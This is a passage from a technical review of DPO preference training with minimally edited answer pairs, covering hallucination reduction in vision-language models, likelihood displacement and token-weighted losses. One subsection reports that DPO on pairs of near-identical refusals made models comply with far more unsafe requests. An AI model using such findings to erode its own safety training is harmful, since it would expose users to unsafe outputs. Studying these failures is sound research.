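The results for object errors are the best evidence for the edited pairs. Tuning on more human-labelled data, in the form of visual questions, had no effect on these errors, while training on the corrections cut them by about a third. Plain DPO achieved the full reduction, so no special loss was needed. This supports Yu and colleagues' argument for their data more than their argument for their loss.

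The abstract reports that the method reduced Muffin's hallucination rate by 34.8 per cent, but this is the relative fall in object errors alone, from 33.6 to 21.9. Errors of any kind fell by 26 per cent in relative terms, or by 15 per cent when measured from the checkpoint where preference training began. On Object HalBench, an automatic test that looks only for common objects in long descriptions, the share of responses with an invented object fell much further, from 50.5 to 12.2 per cent. The ablation did not include that test, so the visual questions may have contributed to the drop there too.

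Yu and colleagues also tried to show what the model had learned. Vision-language models tend to infer objects from the type of scene, such as a person from a street. If the corrections taught the model to distinguish reasonable inference from invention, this tendency should weaken. For the ten most common objects in each of four scenes, the hallucination rate rose by an average of 1.7 points in the scene where the object is typical, against 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, another open model. But the trained model made far fewer errors everywhere, so its rate rose by 43 per cent, from 3.9 to 5.6, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by 42 per cent, from 21.8 to 31.0. Errors prompted by the scene therefore seem to make up no smaller a share of the total than in LLaVA-1.5, as one would expect if the model had become more cautious in general.

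### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 rankings

If small edits direct credit to the right tokens, training on edited pairs should require less data, since the pairs contain no random rewording. Yu and colleagues tested this by replacing their corrections with 2,200 human rankings from the LLaVA-RLHF project. A model trained on only 200 corrections hallucinated about as rarely as the one trained on all 2,200 rankings.

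The comparison changes several things at once. LLaVA-RLHF collected its rankings for another model, with other prompts and annotators, whereas the corrections repaired Muffin's own mistakes. This alone could matter a good deal. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on the corrections, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9 per cent in relative terms, compared with 15 per cent for Muffin. A correction also contains more human work than a ranking. With 2.65 corrected segments per response on average, 200 responses contain about 530 repairs, each with the right content written in. Rankings also mark no segments for dense DPO to emphasise.

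The result does show that 200 corrections can help a great deal, which is useful to anyone planning an annotation budget. It cannot show that they helped because the edits were small. Testing that would require the same annotators to write complete new answers to the same prompts, correcting the same facts but choosing their own wording. The revisions by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues and the span rewrites by CH-Wang and colleagues come closer to such a control, though only for text.

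### A model in the annotator's place

Human correction is slow, and within a year another group had automated it. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-4V annotate a small set of descriptions sentence by sentence, labeling each hallucination with a type, a reason and a severity from 1 to 3. They trained an open model on these annotations to detect hallucinations, then had LLaVA-1.5 rewrite responses using the detector's findings. They estimated that 16,000 pairs would cost $600 this way, compared with $4,800 using human annotators.

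An ablation of this pipeline is the clearest test so far of the condition that the editor must find the fault. On Object HalBench, 46.3 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's responses contained an invented object. Plain DPO on the rewritten pairs reduced this to 6.7 per cent, but only to 42.1 per cent when the rewriter worked without the detector's findings. The same model did the rewriting in both cases, so the difference came from knowing where the errors were. On a test set that Xiao and colleagues labelled by hand, the detector's precision was 87.8 per cent and its recall 88.8 per cent, so about one flagged segment in eight was correct and about one hallucination in nine was missed.

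Xiao and colleagues also built severity into the loss, in a method they call HSA-DPO. It multiplies the rejected response's log-probability ratio by the average severity $S$ of its sentences, with sound sentences counting as zero:

$$m=\beta\left[\rho(y^+\mid x)-S\,\rho(y^-\mid x)\right].$$

The multiplier applies to the whole rejected response, so it cannot help locate the error within it. It also leaves a term of $\beta(1-S)\rho(a\mid x)$ on the prefix, the correct words before the first error. If a five-sentence response has one major error, $S$ is 0.6 and training pushes the prefix's probability up. If it has two major errors and one moderate one, $S$ is 1.6 and training pushes that probability down.

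On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate was 6.7 per cent with plain DPO and 5.3 per cent with HSA-DPO, a difference of about four responses on a test of 300 pictures. A rerun two years later did not reproduce this gain. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the 8,386 pairs that Xiao and colleagues had released, and the rate fell from 53.0 per cent to 37.7 with plain DPO and 38.0 with HSA-DPO. These are single runs with a different evaluation set-up, so they give little indication of why both falls were so much smaller than the original ones. But in neither study did HSA-DPO's more elaborate loss improve much on plain DPO trained on the same pairs.

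Alqahtani and colleagues also had two commercial models check whether each chosen response improved on the rejected one without losing correct content or adding new errors. A pair passed if either model approved it. Even under this lenient rule, 568 pairs (7 per cent) failed, and 1,254 (15 per cent) failed when the instructions included two worked examples. The count varies too much with the instructions to give a reliable error rate, but it suggests that a noticeable minority of automatic edits miss the fault or damage something else. Repairing or removing the failed pairs brought no consistent benefit. The model trained on the first cleaned set, with a different severity term in its loss, reached 36.0 per cent, and the one trained on the second reached 40.3 per cent.

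### Editing the picture as well

Corrections to text leave one bias in place. Only the chosen response in each pair has been edited, so any habit of the editor's marks the better answer. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, remove this bias by editing the picture too. Given a picture and a correct answer, a model plans one small change, such as turning a red car blue. An image editor makes the change, and a language model alters the answer to match. Each answer is right for its own picture and wrong for the other, so it serves once as the chosen response and once as the rejected one. No preference for particular words can therefore lower the loss on both pairs.

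Deng and colleagues made 19,453 such samples and compared them with an existing set in which an image generator produced the second picture, which differed from the first in many ways. The edited pairs were harder for models to distinguish during training, as expected if the easy cues were gone. Models trained on the edited pairs scored slightly higher on average across five benchmarks. With plain DPO, one 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.08 points and another gained 1.11. The 0.08 gain is negligible, and the two sets differed in their answers as well as their pictures, but scores improved with every training method they tried.

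Their own method, which shows the model both pictures side by side, also includes a mask, so that only the edited tokens count in the part of the loss that uses a single picture. This is the extreme case of dense DPO, where every token outside the edit has a weight of zero. Removing the mask lowered the overall score from 63.35 to 63.10, though some individual scores rose. Removing the terms that reward a high probability for the chosen response lowered the overall score to 61.15, a drop almost nine times as large. Keeping the chosen response probable therefore mattered more than focusing on the edited tokens, at least when the pairs were already minimal.

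### Fewer errors or fewer claims

Correcting hallucinations introduces a bias of its own. Annotators often delete invented objects, but they have no reason to add objects that the model overlooked, so over many pairs the chosen responses tend to name fewer things than the rejected ones. This difference is a shallow feature in the sense of $Y_s$, and the editing itself creates it. A model that learned to name fewer things would hallucinate less without getting any better at recognising what is in an image.

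Some of the results fit this suspicion. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per response as their trained model, with nearly the same share of wrong mentions (7.3 per cent for GPT-4V and 7.5 for their model). When they fine-tuned their model on GPT-4V's fuller descriptions, it named 1.8 times as many objects as before, but its hallucination rate went back up to 75.3 per cent. Xiao and colleagues report coverage, the share of the objects in a picture that a description mentions, on the AMBER benchmark. Training LLaVA-1.5 with HSA-DPO lowered its coverage from 51.0 to 47.3 per cent, and in the rerun by Alqahtani and colleagues it fell from 51.7 to about 50.

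The best counter-example is another model from the same experiments, Qwen-VL-Chat, which Xiao and colleagues trained with plain DPO on rewrites of its own responses. The share of its responses with a hallucination fell from 31.0 to 19.7 per cent on AMBER while coverage stayed at 53.2, so saying less about the annotated objects cannot explain the drop. It is unclear why LLaVA-1.5 lost coverage and Qwen-VL-Chat did not.

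A lower hallucination rate is hard to weigh against a loss of coverage, so Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, compared models' hallucination rates at equal coverage. Lee added a constant to the logit of the token that ends an answer, which made the original LLaVA-1.5-7B stop earlier and name fewer objects, and adjusted the constant until the model covered as many objects as a preference-trained version of it. For three public preference-trained checkpoints, stopping early reproduced between 58 and 86 per cent of the improvement in hallucination rate. None of the three learned from inserted or corrected errors, so the loss of coverage is not peculiar to edited pairs. At equal coverage, one of them, RLAIF-V, which learned from AI feedback, still had a hallucination rate more than four points lower than the original model's.

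A fourth checkpoint in Lee's study, HA-DPO, is closer to the present case because its developers inserted hallucinations into the rejected responses. Its hallucination rate was only 2.3 points below the original model's, and at equal coverage there was no measurable improvement. The estimates were 1.5 points worse than the original model on one set of pictures and 1.1 points better on another, and both intervals include zero. When Lee made the models write for longer, HA-DPO recovered 58 per cent of its lost coverage on the main test, while the other three checkpoints mostly repeated objects they had already named and recovered at most 9 per cent. This would be expected if training had mainly taught HA-DPO to stop sooner, as the pair with the deleted sentence might, but one checkpoint is weak evidence. Lee tested neither Yu and colleagues' model nor HSA-DPO, and testing both at equal coverage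 would settle much of this question.

The trade-off between making fewer errors and giving more information is also common outside preference training. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) compares current methods for reducing hallucination on LLaVA-NeXT-7B and finds that none both lowers the error rate and raises the amount of information.

The strongest recent support for precise credit comes from work that uses no preference pairs. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on its own fresh descriptions. They annotated 5,000 pictures for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object, so that a program could check each claim. Each clause gets its own reward or penalty, which applies only to the tokens in that clause. A clause scores −1 if it names an object that isn't in the picture, +1 if it names a real object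 for the first time, and −0.1 if it names no object.

When Long and colleagues instead gave each response a single score for its hallucination rate, the rate fell to 4 per cent, largely because the model made fewer claims, and coverage collapsed. When they assigned credit by clause, coverage on AMBER rose from 64.0 to 73.2 per cent while the share of wrong mentions stayed just below 5 per cent. Part of this gain must come from the explicit reward for naming new objects. But a single score that rewarded both accuracy and coverage did worse, because the hallucination rate climbed to 17 per cent as coverage rose. The location of the credit therefore seems to matter in itself, as Yu and colleagues supposed.

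But finer credit was not always better. When Long and colleagues also tried assigning it object by object, training became unstable, and coverage and hallucinations rose together. They attribute this to breaking up units of meaning. Clauses worked best for these descriptions, and a clause is larger than the single noun or number that a minimal edit often changes.

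## The case that near-identical pairs harm the good answer

In preference training, the chosen response can lose probability even as its margin over the rejected one grows. This effect, called likelihood displacement, gives reason to doubt the assumption behind small edits that the text two answers share is harmless. Razin and colleagues measure it by comparing the average log-probability of the chosen responses before and after training. The lost probability goes to other responses. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the Apollo pair, a shift from "returned to Earth" to "came back to Earth" would be benign, while a shift from 1969 to 1970 would be catastrophic.

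### One prompt and one token

In 2024, Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the smallest possible case, a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say such a thing. They briefly fine-tuned three models in the ordinary way, then trained each on a single prompt for 100 steps of DPO. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs, and the token's net gain by step 100.

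| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall | Net gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | little or none |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | little or none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.86 |

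The falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96, but several started from a peak that training had produced. In OLMo-1B, the probability of Yes rose by 0.87 within five steps, then fell to 0.27, which was still above its starting point. In four of the six cases the chosen token ended up more probable than it began, so these cases do not count as displacement under the before-and-after definition. They do show that further training can undo much of the gain from the first few steps.

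The case of No and Never is more worrying because training raised the probability of the opposite answer. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer No over Never, the probability of Yes rose by 0.40 on average in the first five steps, and Yes was among the three tokens that gained most in all eight stable runs. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and "no" with a leading space, a separate token with the same meaning, had gained 0.90. This catastrophic phase was short, but the early steps may be the ones that matter, because in ordinary training a model sees each pair only a few times. The effect also varied between models. In Gemma-2B, a variant of yes was among the top gainers in at most three of ten runs, although without the initial fine-tuning Yes was among them in seven.

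### How preferring No over Never can raise Yes

A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, Yes, No and Never, and the hidden state is a single number $h$. Each token's logit is $h$ times its output vector, also a single number, plus a fixed bias. Let the output vectors be +2 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never, and let the biases set their probabilities to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The vectors for No and Never have the same sign, as those of two words with similar meanings plausibly would.

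The margin depends on the logit of No minus the logit of Never, and this difference grows by $-1-(-2)=1$ for each unit of $h$. DPO therefore raises $h$. A small increase $\varepsilon$ changes the three logits by $2\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ and $-2\varepsilon$. The average of these changes, weighted by the probabilities, is $-0.8\varepsilon$, and subtracting it gives the changes in log-probability:

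$$\Delta\log p(\text{Yes})=2.8\,\varepsilon,\qquad \Delta\log p(\text{No})=-0.2\,\varepsilon,\qquad \Delta\log p(\text{Never})=-1.2\,\varepsilon.$$

No has gained $\varepsilon$ relative to Never, so the loss falls, but No has become less likely and Yes has gained the most. In this model, Never is a more extreme version of No, so separating the two means moving towards Yes.

This displacement could not happen if training could set the three logits independently. In that case, the formula for the edited token gives $+0.3\varepsilon$ for No, $-1.7\varepsilon$ for Never and $-0.7\varepsilon$ for Yes. The chosen token's change is $\varepsilon(1-p_c+p_r)$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, and it is never negative. Displacement at a single position therefore requires tokens to share parameters, as they share $h$ here.

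A real model trains its output vectors as well, which works in the chosen token's favour. In the toy case this adds $0.3h^2\varepsilon$ to the change for No, so No loses probability only while $h^2$ is below two thirds. Razin and colleagues prove the general version. With $w_z$ for the output vector of token $z$, the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$M-(1-p_c+p_r)\langle w_c,w_r\rangle-\sum_{z\ne c,r}p_z\langle w_z,\,w_c-w_r\rangle,$$

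where $M$ is never negative and grows with the squared lengths of the hidden state and the two output vectors. The second term lowers the rate when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output vectors. The third lowers it when other likely tokens lie in the direction that leads from the rejected token to the chosen one, and those same tokens gain the most.

That direction may have little to do with the chosen token. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors of No and Never had a component of length 0.16 along No and 3.14 perpendicular to it. Yet the chosen token's probability fell least in this case of the six. The geometry is therefore better at explaining how Yes can gain probability than at predicting how much No will lose.

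The years in the Apollo pair could behave the same way. The output vectors for 1968 and 1969 are probably similar, and if a model arranges years roughly in order, the direction from 1968 to 1969 also points towards 1970.

### A similarity score for longer answers

In a longer answer, every position has its own hidden state. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $S^-$ the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

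$$\text{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\lVert S^+\rVert^2.$$

The first term is large when the hidden states of the two responses point in similar directions, so that lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. The second term represents the opposite effect, in which the chosen response's tokens raise one another's probability. A higher score should mean more displacement.

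The score simplifies an exact result. In the underlying theorem, each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions there. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one because, on average, more than 69 per cent were positive in the models and datasets they examined.

This simplification loses important information about a minimally edited pair, because the hidden states are identical in both answers up to and including the one that predicts the edited token. Only the suffix can make $S^-$ differ from $S^+$, which in the Apollo pair leaves seven positions out of fifteen. If the edit is the last token, the score is exactly zero whatever the edit was. All one-token pairs therefore score zero, including "Yes over No" and "No over Never".

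At the edited token, however, the exact coefficient in the chosen response's favour exceeds the one against it by $1-p_c+p_r$, which is the upward push on the chosen token when the logits are independent. CHES sets both coefficients to one, which removes this push. It therefore ignores the part of the gradient that small edits are meant to produce, so a high score for an edited pair is weaker evidence of harm than the same score for two separately written answers.

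### Does a small edit distance predict harm?

Arka Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of ordinary preference pairs. They ranked the pairs by similarity, took five subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained the model with DPO on each subset separately.

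When they ranked the pairs by CHES, the order of the subsets exactly matched the severity of displacement. The chosen responses lost a good deal of probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained some in the lowest-scoring one. Ranking the pairs by edit distance produced no such pattern. The chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset, including most of those where the chosen and rejected responses were worded similarly, and the few drops were small. A second dataset, AlpacaFarm, gave similar results.

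This counts against edit distance as a general warning sign, but we can infer little from it about deliberate edits. Ordinary datasets contain hardly any pairs that differ in a single word, and even the most similar group in Jiang and colleagues' data was far from that. Edit distance could be uninformative among ordinary pairs and still matter a great deal when it is close to zero. Razin and colleagues accept that Pal and colleagues had produced displacement with small edits in controlled settings.

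The success of CHES doesn't transfer straightforwardly to minimally edited pairs either, because part of it may be due to length. In the pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer. Over 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden states were positive in Llama-3-8B, so extra tokens in the rejected response tend to raise the score. Razin and colleagues compared CHES with edit distance and with the similarity of the final hidden states, but not with the difference in length. Minimally edited pairs barely differ in length, so whatever CHES predicts through length doesn't apply to them.

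### Training refusals against refusals

The most striking evidence of catastrophic displacement comes from an attempt to make models refuse more unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, on prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 unsafe prompts. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model itself and preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. If both refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose between them.

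After one epoch of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 33.4 per cent of the training prompts, down from 74.4. Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and both models did similarly badly on held-out test prompts. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both sampled answers had been refusals. Training had mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and probability moved to compliant answers, much as it had moved from No to Yes. The learning rate was the highest that kept training stable, 50 times the rate in the one-token experiment, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

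Razin and colleagues then compared two remedies. One was to add a log-likelihood term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. The other was to train only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES after normalising for length. Both prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate further.

The comparison is not quite fair to the log-likelihood term. With about 370 prompts in the training set, the filter kept fewer than twenty pairs, and it stopped working once it kept more than about 15 per cent of the data. Pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer tended to have the lowest scores, so the filter mainly selected pairs whose labels reflected the intended preference. The log-likelihood term was applied to the whole dataset, including pairs in which both answers complied, where it raises the probability of a harmful chosen response.

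A similar filter would probably reject most minimally edited pairs. If the average hidden states of two answers have the same magnitude, the normalised score is at most zero, and it equals zero when the averages are identical. Edited pairs would score close to that maximum.

Yet the refusal pairs resemble edited pairs in only one respect. Two refusals express the same purpose in different words, whereas a good edit keeps nearly all the wording and changes the meaning. For example, changing "I can't help with that" to "I can help with that" barely alters the text but reverses the behaviour that the training is meant to affect. The refusal experiment shows the danger of training on pairs whose difference doesn't matter, but it is much weaker evidence against pairs that differ only in something important.

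### Where the lost probability goes

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show that the DPO loss doesn't rule out such outcomes. Suppose each response appears in only one pair and the model can set its probability freely. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the chosen responses' probabilities stay above zero, however slightly. Almost all the probability can therefore end up on responses that never appeared in training. A larger $\beta$ may slow progress towards such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

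Fisch and colleagues study which texts become more likely using a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a single weight and ignores order and context. DPO raises the weights of words that are more frequent in the chosen response and lowers the weights of words that are more frequent in the rejected one. They prove that the chosen response becomes less likely relative to a text that repeats one word, the one whose frequency in the chosen response most exceeds its frequency in the rejected one. For the Apollo pair, this text is "1969" repeated fifteen times. They also conclude that this decline is faster when the two responses are similar.

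For the Apollo pair, assume a vocabulary of 50,000 words, all equally likely at first, and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The chosen response becomes more likely until the probability of 1969 reaches about one fifteenth, its share of the response, at a margin of about 1.6. After that, raising 1969 further lowers the combined log-probability of the other fourteen words by more than it raises that of 1969, and at a margin of about 2.2 the whole response is less likely than it was at the start. If the answers differed in five words instead of one, each weight would have to move only a fifth as far to reach the same margin, and the response would still be gaining probability.

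The harm is therefore not immediate, even in this model. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls at every step, but the probability itself can rise for a while beneath that bound. A language model can also use context to make 1969 more likely after "landed on the Moon in" without making it more likely everywhere. The bag of words is the extreme case in which an edit affects every position equally.

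Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way good answers can lose probability, the squeezing effect. Pushing down one token's log-probability lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and less likely tokens can lose probability even though training didn't target them. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and training pushes down only the third. Their log-probabilities change in the ratio +0.26, −0.24 and −1.34. If the probabilities are 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01 instead, the ratio is +0.14, −0.37 and −1.60. The middle token's log-probability falls more when the token being pushed down was already improbable.

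Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs. The chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both all became less likely. The probability moved instead to the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response, whether or not those tokens made a good answer. Their combined log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

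Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model beat the ordinary one in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude. For the Apollo pair, this would mean training the model to give 1968 as the landing date before training it not to, which seems a strange way to correct a fact.

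The squeezing effect cannot do this harm at the first edited token if the hidden state stays fixed, because the upward push on the chosen token offsets the side effects there. Razin and colleagues make the same objection for one-token answers in general. Squeezing can still occur later in the rejected response, where each token has its own context. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, finds squeezing with "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. A response containing an implausible error that an editor made up might well be an easy negative.

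### When a fall is harmless

Defenders of DPO can reply that a fall in the chosen response's probability often does no damage. Razin and colleagues grant this, since developers have used DPO successfully in many models. A long answer has many acceptable variants, and any one of them can become less likely without the model's answers getting worse. If a 200-token answer loses 10 nats of log-probability, for example, each token becomes only about 5 per cent less likely on average.

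Some researchers go further and call the fall inevitable, in an argument that *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises. It rests on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)\le 0.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. Any departure from the reference model must therefore lower the average log-probability of the reference model's own answers. If the chosen responses are typical of those answers, we should expect their log-probability to fall somewhat too.

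But the average covers both good and bad answers. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes this to 0.9 for the better one and 0.1 for the worse. The average log-ratio is −0.51, which is negative as the identity requires, even though the better answer has become more likely. The argument shows only that a fall in the better answer's probability doesn't prove training has failed, not that such a fall is inevitable.

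The reply also works less well where few continuations are correct. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often lowered scores in mathematics and reasoning, which they count as catastrophic displacement. In an edited pair, often only a few tokens would be correct at the edit. "Returned" in the suffix can lose probability to "came back" without making the answer worse, but nearly all the probability that 1969 loses at the edit must go to wrong years, so a fall of the same size can do much more harm there.

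### Limiting what the rejected response can contribute

If the trouble comes from lowering the rejected response without limit, the loss could impose a limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, propose Bounded DPO (BDPO), which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x).$$

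The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$, even if the model stops producing the rejected response altogether. This yields a guarantee for the chosen response. If training starts from the reference model and the loss on a single pair never rises, the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ to the mixture can never drop below its starting value. It follows that

$$\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\ge(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x).$$

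When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability. This guarantee doesn't cover every pair in ordinary training, because the average loss over a large dataset can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

Cho and colleagues prefer this to a log-likelihood term because the weight of such a term is hard to set. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a weight of 1, the term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its relative strength grows as the DPO gradient shrinks. Their experiments used ordinary training pairs, not near-identical ones. On IFEval, a test of 541 instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3 after BDPO, 73.5 after DPO with a log-likelihood term and 72.7 after plain DPO. Each score comes from a single run and has a standard error of about two points. BDPO also scored highest with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, on both IFEval and school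 mathematics, which makes a small real advantage more plausible.

On a minimally edited pair, BDPO would change what the model learns from. Its gradient is proportional to $g^+-w\,g^-$, where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities and

$$w=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, $w$ starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.09 once the rejected response has a tenth of its original probability. The shared prefix no longer cancels, because the chosen response pushes it up with full weight and the rejected response pushes it down with weight $w$. This weighting also helps the suffix. In the earlier example, "returned" received a net push of −0.3 when the two contexts shared a representation. Under BDPO, the push would be −0.1 at first and about +0.06 by the time $w$ reached 0.09.

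BDPO would thus protect the correct words around the edit by training on them directly. As the rejected response becomes less likely, the loss becomes ordinary training on the whole chosen response, and the edited token shares the gradient with every other token the model is unsure of.

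## The case that the loss must weigh tokens itself

A small edit shows where two answers differ, but not how much each differing token matters. Suppose the chosen response is "Neil Armstrong first walked on the Moon in July 1969" and the rejected response is "Buzz Aldrin first walked on the Moon during July 1969". Three tokens differ. The name is wrong, while the change from "in" to "during" is harmless. Within the name, "Buzz" introduces the error, and "Aldrin" follows almost automatically. Plain DPO gives these three tokens and the shared words around them the same weight in the margin. On this view, the loss should weight tokens even when the edits are careful.

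### What a token weight does

Write $\rho^+_t$ and $\rho^-_t$ for the log-probability ratios of the $t$-th token in the chosen and rejected response. The weighted margin is

$$m_w=\beta\sum_t w^+_t\,\rho^+_t-\beta\sum_t w^-_t\,\rho^-_t,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m_w)$ as before. Plain DPO sets every weight to 1. If the weights count as constants during differentiation, each one simply multiplies its token's gradient.

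A weight also acts as a local $\beta$. The log-probability of a token with a weight of 4 has to change only a quarter as much to contribute the same amount to the margin. In the Apollo pair, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the two edited tokens had to supply 20 nats between them to reach a margin of 2. If both had a weight of 4, they would need only 5. Weighting the edit therefore reduces the oddly large change in probability that training on a one-word difference produces at a single position.

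Token weighting has a drawback at the shared prefix, which now contributes $\beta\sum_t(w^+_t-w^-_t)\rho_t$ to the margin. This term vanishes only if each prefix token has the same weight in both answers. The weighted loss also loses DPO's exact derivation from reward maximisation, as Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge, so a weighting scheme needs experimental support.

The methods differ mainly in where the weights come from. The simplest source is the edit itself. Dense DPO gives edited tokens a fixed extra weight, and *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for the rejected response alone. BMC, by Jiang and colleagues, uses the model's confidence in each differing token. TIS-DPO compares the predictions of two other models, Se-DPO measures how far each token's probability has already moved, and GAW-PO tests whether penalising a token would work against the chosen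 response. TAB-PO leaves the preference loss unchanged and adds a log-likelihood term for selected tokens.

### Confidence as the weight

BMC edits each preference pair and then weights its tokens in the loss. GPT-4 minimally corrects the rejected response, using the original chosen response as a guide, and the corrected version replaces the chosen response in the loss. For question answering and mathematics, the rejected responses came from the model being trained. If GPT-4 judged one of these responses good enough already, the pair was removed for both BMC and the baselines. This removed 31 per cent of the pairs in question answering and 43 per cent in mathematics.

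A program then aligns the two answers by Levenshtein distance and marks the tokens that differ. Each of these gets the weight

$$w_t=1+\min\left(\frac{1}{p_t},\,\delta\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model currently gives the token and $\delta$ is a cap, set between 2 and 3 depending on the task. All other tokens keep a weight of 1. Since no probability exceeds one, every differing token has a weight of at least 2. With $\delta$ at 2, the weights all lie between 2 and 3, and any token with a probability below one half gets the maximum. Confidence therefore plays a fairly small part in the formula, and most of the emphasis comes from the mere fact that a token differs.

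Jiang and colleagues give larger weights to less probable tokens in both the chosen and the rejected response. In the chosen response, a low probability means that the model still has something to learn. In the rejected response, this weighting puts the penalty on the start of the error, because the model is usually most confident in the later tokens of a wrong span. They considered penalizing confident errors most heavily instead, but decided against it because the penalty would then fall on those later tokens. After "Buzz", for example, "Aldrin" is the right continuation even though the full name is the wrong answer, so a heavy penalty on it would teach the model something false about Aldrin's name.

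Plain DPO already does much of this weighting, because a token's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches one. Suppose the model gives "Buzz" a probability of 0.01 and "Aldrin" 0.98 after it. Plain DPO pushes their logits down by about 1 and 0.02. With $\delta$ at 2, the weights increase these pushes to about 3 and 0.04, so the ratio between them rises from 50 to a little over 70.

The rule is harder to defend for one-token errors, which have no later tokens for it to spare. It gives less weight to confident mistakes, which most need correcting. If the model gives the false year 1968 a probability of 0.9, the error has a weight of about 2.1. If the probability is 0.1, the weight is 3.

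### What the weights add to the edit

Jiang and colleagues trained models on ordinary pairs and on edited pairs, in each case weighting tokens either equally or by confidence. They used Llama-2-7B for question answering and mathematics, and Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for instruction following. The table gives average accuracy for question answering and mathematics, and win rates against GPT-4 Turbo for instruction following. The win rates are corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 but not on Arena-Hard.

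| Pairs and weights | Questions | Maths | AlpacaEval 2, Llama | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Llama | Arena-Hard, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, equal | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 17.6 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary, confidence | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Edited, equal | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| Edited, confidence | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 18.1 | 17.6 |

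The token weights added 0.5 to 2.2 points on edited pairs and 0.3 to 1.8 on ordinary pairs, so they helped about as much with or without editing. Editing alone added more points than weighting alone in five of the six columns.

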